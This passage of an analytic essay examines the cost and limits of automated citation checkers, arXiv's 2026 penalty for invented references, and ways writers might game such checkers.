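He and colleagues estimate that checking one citation costs 1.1 to 1.2 cents, of which about one cent pays for a model to read the full source. Checking a paper with 60 cited claims, which is typical of those that Mocan and colleagues tested, would cost about 70 cents, compared with four cents for RefChecker. RefVerifier takes about 11 minutes for such a paper, most of it spent fetching sources. Human annotators cost far more. Hirsch and colleagues paid theirs $35 an hour, and each sentence took about ten minutes, or almost $6 of work.

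Adding a citation to a post still costs less than checking it. He et al. paid only about a tenth of a cent to have a model rewrite a claim, and writing a sentence with a link should cost about the same. But the check doesn't have to be as cheap as the marker, because one check serves everyone who sees the post. A platform with 10 million new cited posts a day would pay about $110,000 a day to check one citation in each. Checking only the 1% about to reach the most readers would cost about $1,100 a day.

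Limiting checks to save money can let wrong citations through. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and can review whether its sources support each sentence. To reduce cost, it runs this review only if the draft has fewer than three citations, fewer than two different sources, or an important sentence with no citation. A draft with none of these faults would skip the review even if every citation were wrong.

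### Why balance and civility are harder to check

Even a perfect support check can't establish that a post gives each side the weight it deserves. Mocan and colleagues define their task as checking whether a source supports a claim "regardless of external consensus". A post that accurately reported one small, flawed study against a vaccine would pass. To check the weighting, the software would have to compare the post with the rest of the research, and the post may not cite any of it.

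For some questions, a systematic review is a good substitute. Systematic reviews combine the available studies, and a program could compare a post about vaccines with a recent one. But somebody has to choose the review, and probably nobody has written one about bus lanes on a particular street. No review could settle questions of value, such as the voting age, and asking opponents whether a post describes their view fairly doesn't test whether the view deserves equal space.

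A classifier can check whether a comment is worded civilly, but not whether the writer means to listen. The closest evidence is what he does later, such as whether he answers objections or ever concedes a point. This evidence arrives only after the platform has ranked his comment, and newcomers have none. A model can also write a concession like "you're right about the parking" as easily as a polite opening, so the platform would have to check whether he stops repeating the claim he gave up. It may be more sensible to reward the absence of insults for its own sake, without treating it as a sign of good faith.

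### Making false references costly

A platform can punish the false citations it finds instead of checking every citation. This restores the condition in Spence's model, because citing a source becomes riskier for people who haven't checked it than for people who have. Until recently, people had little reason to fear punishment for false citations. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the biomedical papers in which Topaz's team found invented references.

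In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal. These safeguards are necessary because false alarms are common.

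The original announcement said that after their ban ended, authors would need acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue before they could post a paper. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would require this only in some cases, and typically for just three papers.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that thousands of papers a year may contain invented references and that staff must judge every case and appeal. He argues that authors will have little reason to change if staff pursue only a few cases.

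But authors can now avoid the risk with a four-cent check. If arXiv caught one offender in a hundred, the check would be worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than $4 to avoid a year's ban. So the ban could deter authors who weigh the risk, even if arXiv catches few offenders. It would probably have less effect on paper mills, which can submit under other names.

A four-cent check only removes references to works that don't exist. An author who hasn't read his sources can run one and still leave unsupported citations in the paper. Invented references have also been a clue that nobody read a paper's sources, and editors will lose that clue if every careless author runs a checker first.

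Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban has reduced invented references, but submissions have kept rising. Gault (2026) reports that they had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. In March, arXiv received more than 30,000 new papers in a month for the first time. On 1 October it limited each person to two new submissions a month, yet it received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

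These totals don't show what share of papers contain invented references, so the ban may still have worked. The limit is less targeted, because it restricts careful authors as well as careless ones. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) notes that a team can get around the limit by having different members submit, while someone who works alone can't.

Researchers could test whether the ban reduces invented references by applying Zhao and colleagues' method to arXiv papers from before and after May 2026, and to papers on servers without a similar penalty. If invented references became less common only on arXiv, better models would be an unlikely explanation. Checking whether the cited sources support the claims in a sample of the same papers would show whether authors had started reading their sources or were only running a reference checker.

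### Writing for the checker

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools against model-written papers have a short useful life, partly because "users react to arXiv measures". If a tool checked whether the evidence supports a claim, some reactions would be welcome, such as changing the claim to fit the evidence.

But a careless writer could keep submitting drafts until the checker makes a mistake. Even if each unsupported draft has only a 25% chance of passing, at least one of ten will probably pass. A careful writer would almost certainly pass within ten tries too, so passing would hardly distinguish the two writers. The platform can limit the number of tries, but the careless writer can practise on a similar checker at home.

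A writer can also pass the check by claiming very little. RefVerifier applies a looser standard to cautious wording such as "may indicate", so that careful authors aren't penalized. A writer who knew this could claim that bus lanes "may affect sales", and almost any review of the subject would support him. He could also cite a page he had written himself, which the judge in *Dr.Credit* would accept because it is instructed to ignore a source's authority.

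Software that repairs citations can make matters worse. *AtomCite* (2026), which covers business and legal documents, warns that an automatic correction can delete a true statement or attach a fabricated claim to a plausible page. The fabrication would then be harder to spot.

A platform could make some of this harder by asking for the supporting passage along with the link, as Wiki Education does. The software would then not have to search the whole document. A model can supply a passage too, but if the software can read the source, it can easily catch an invented one.
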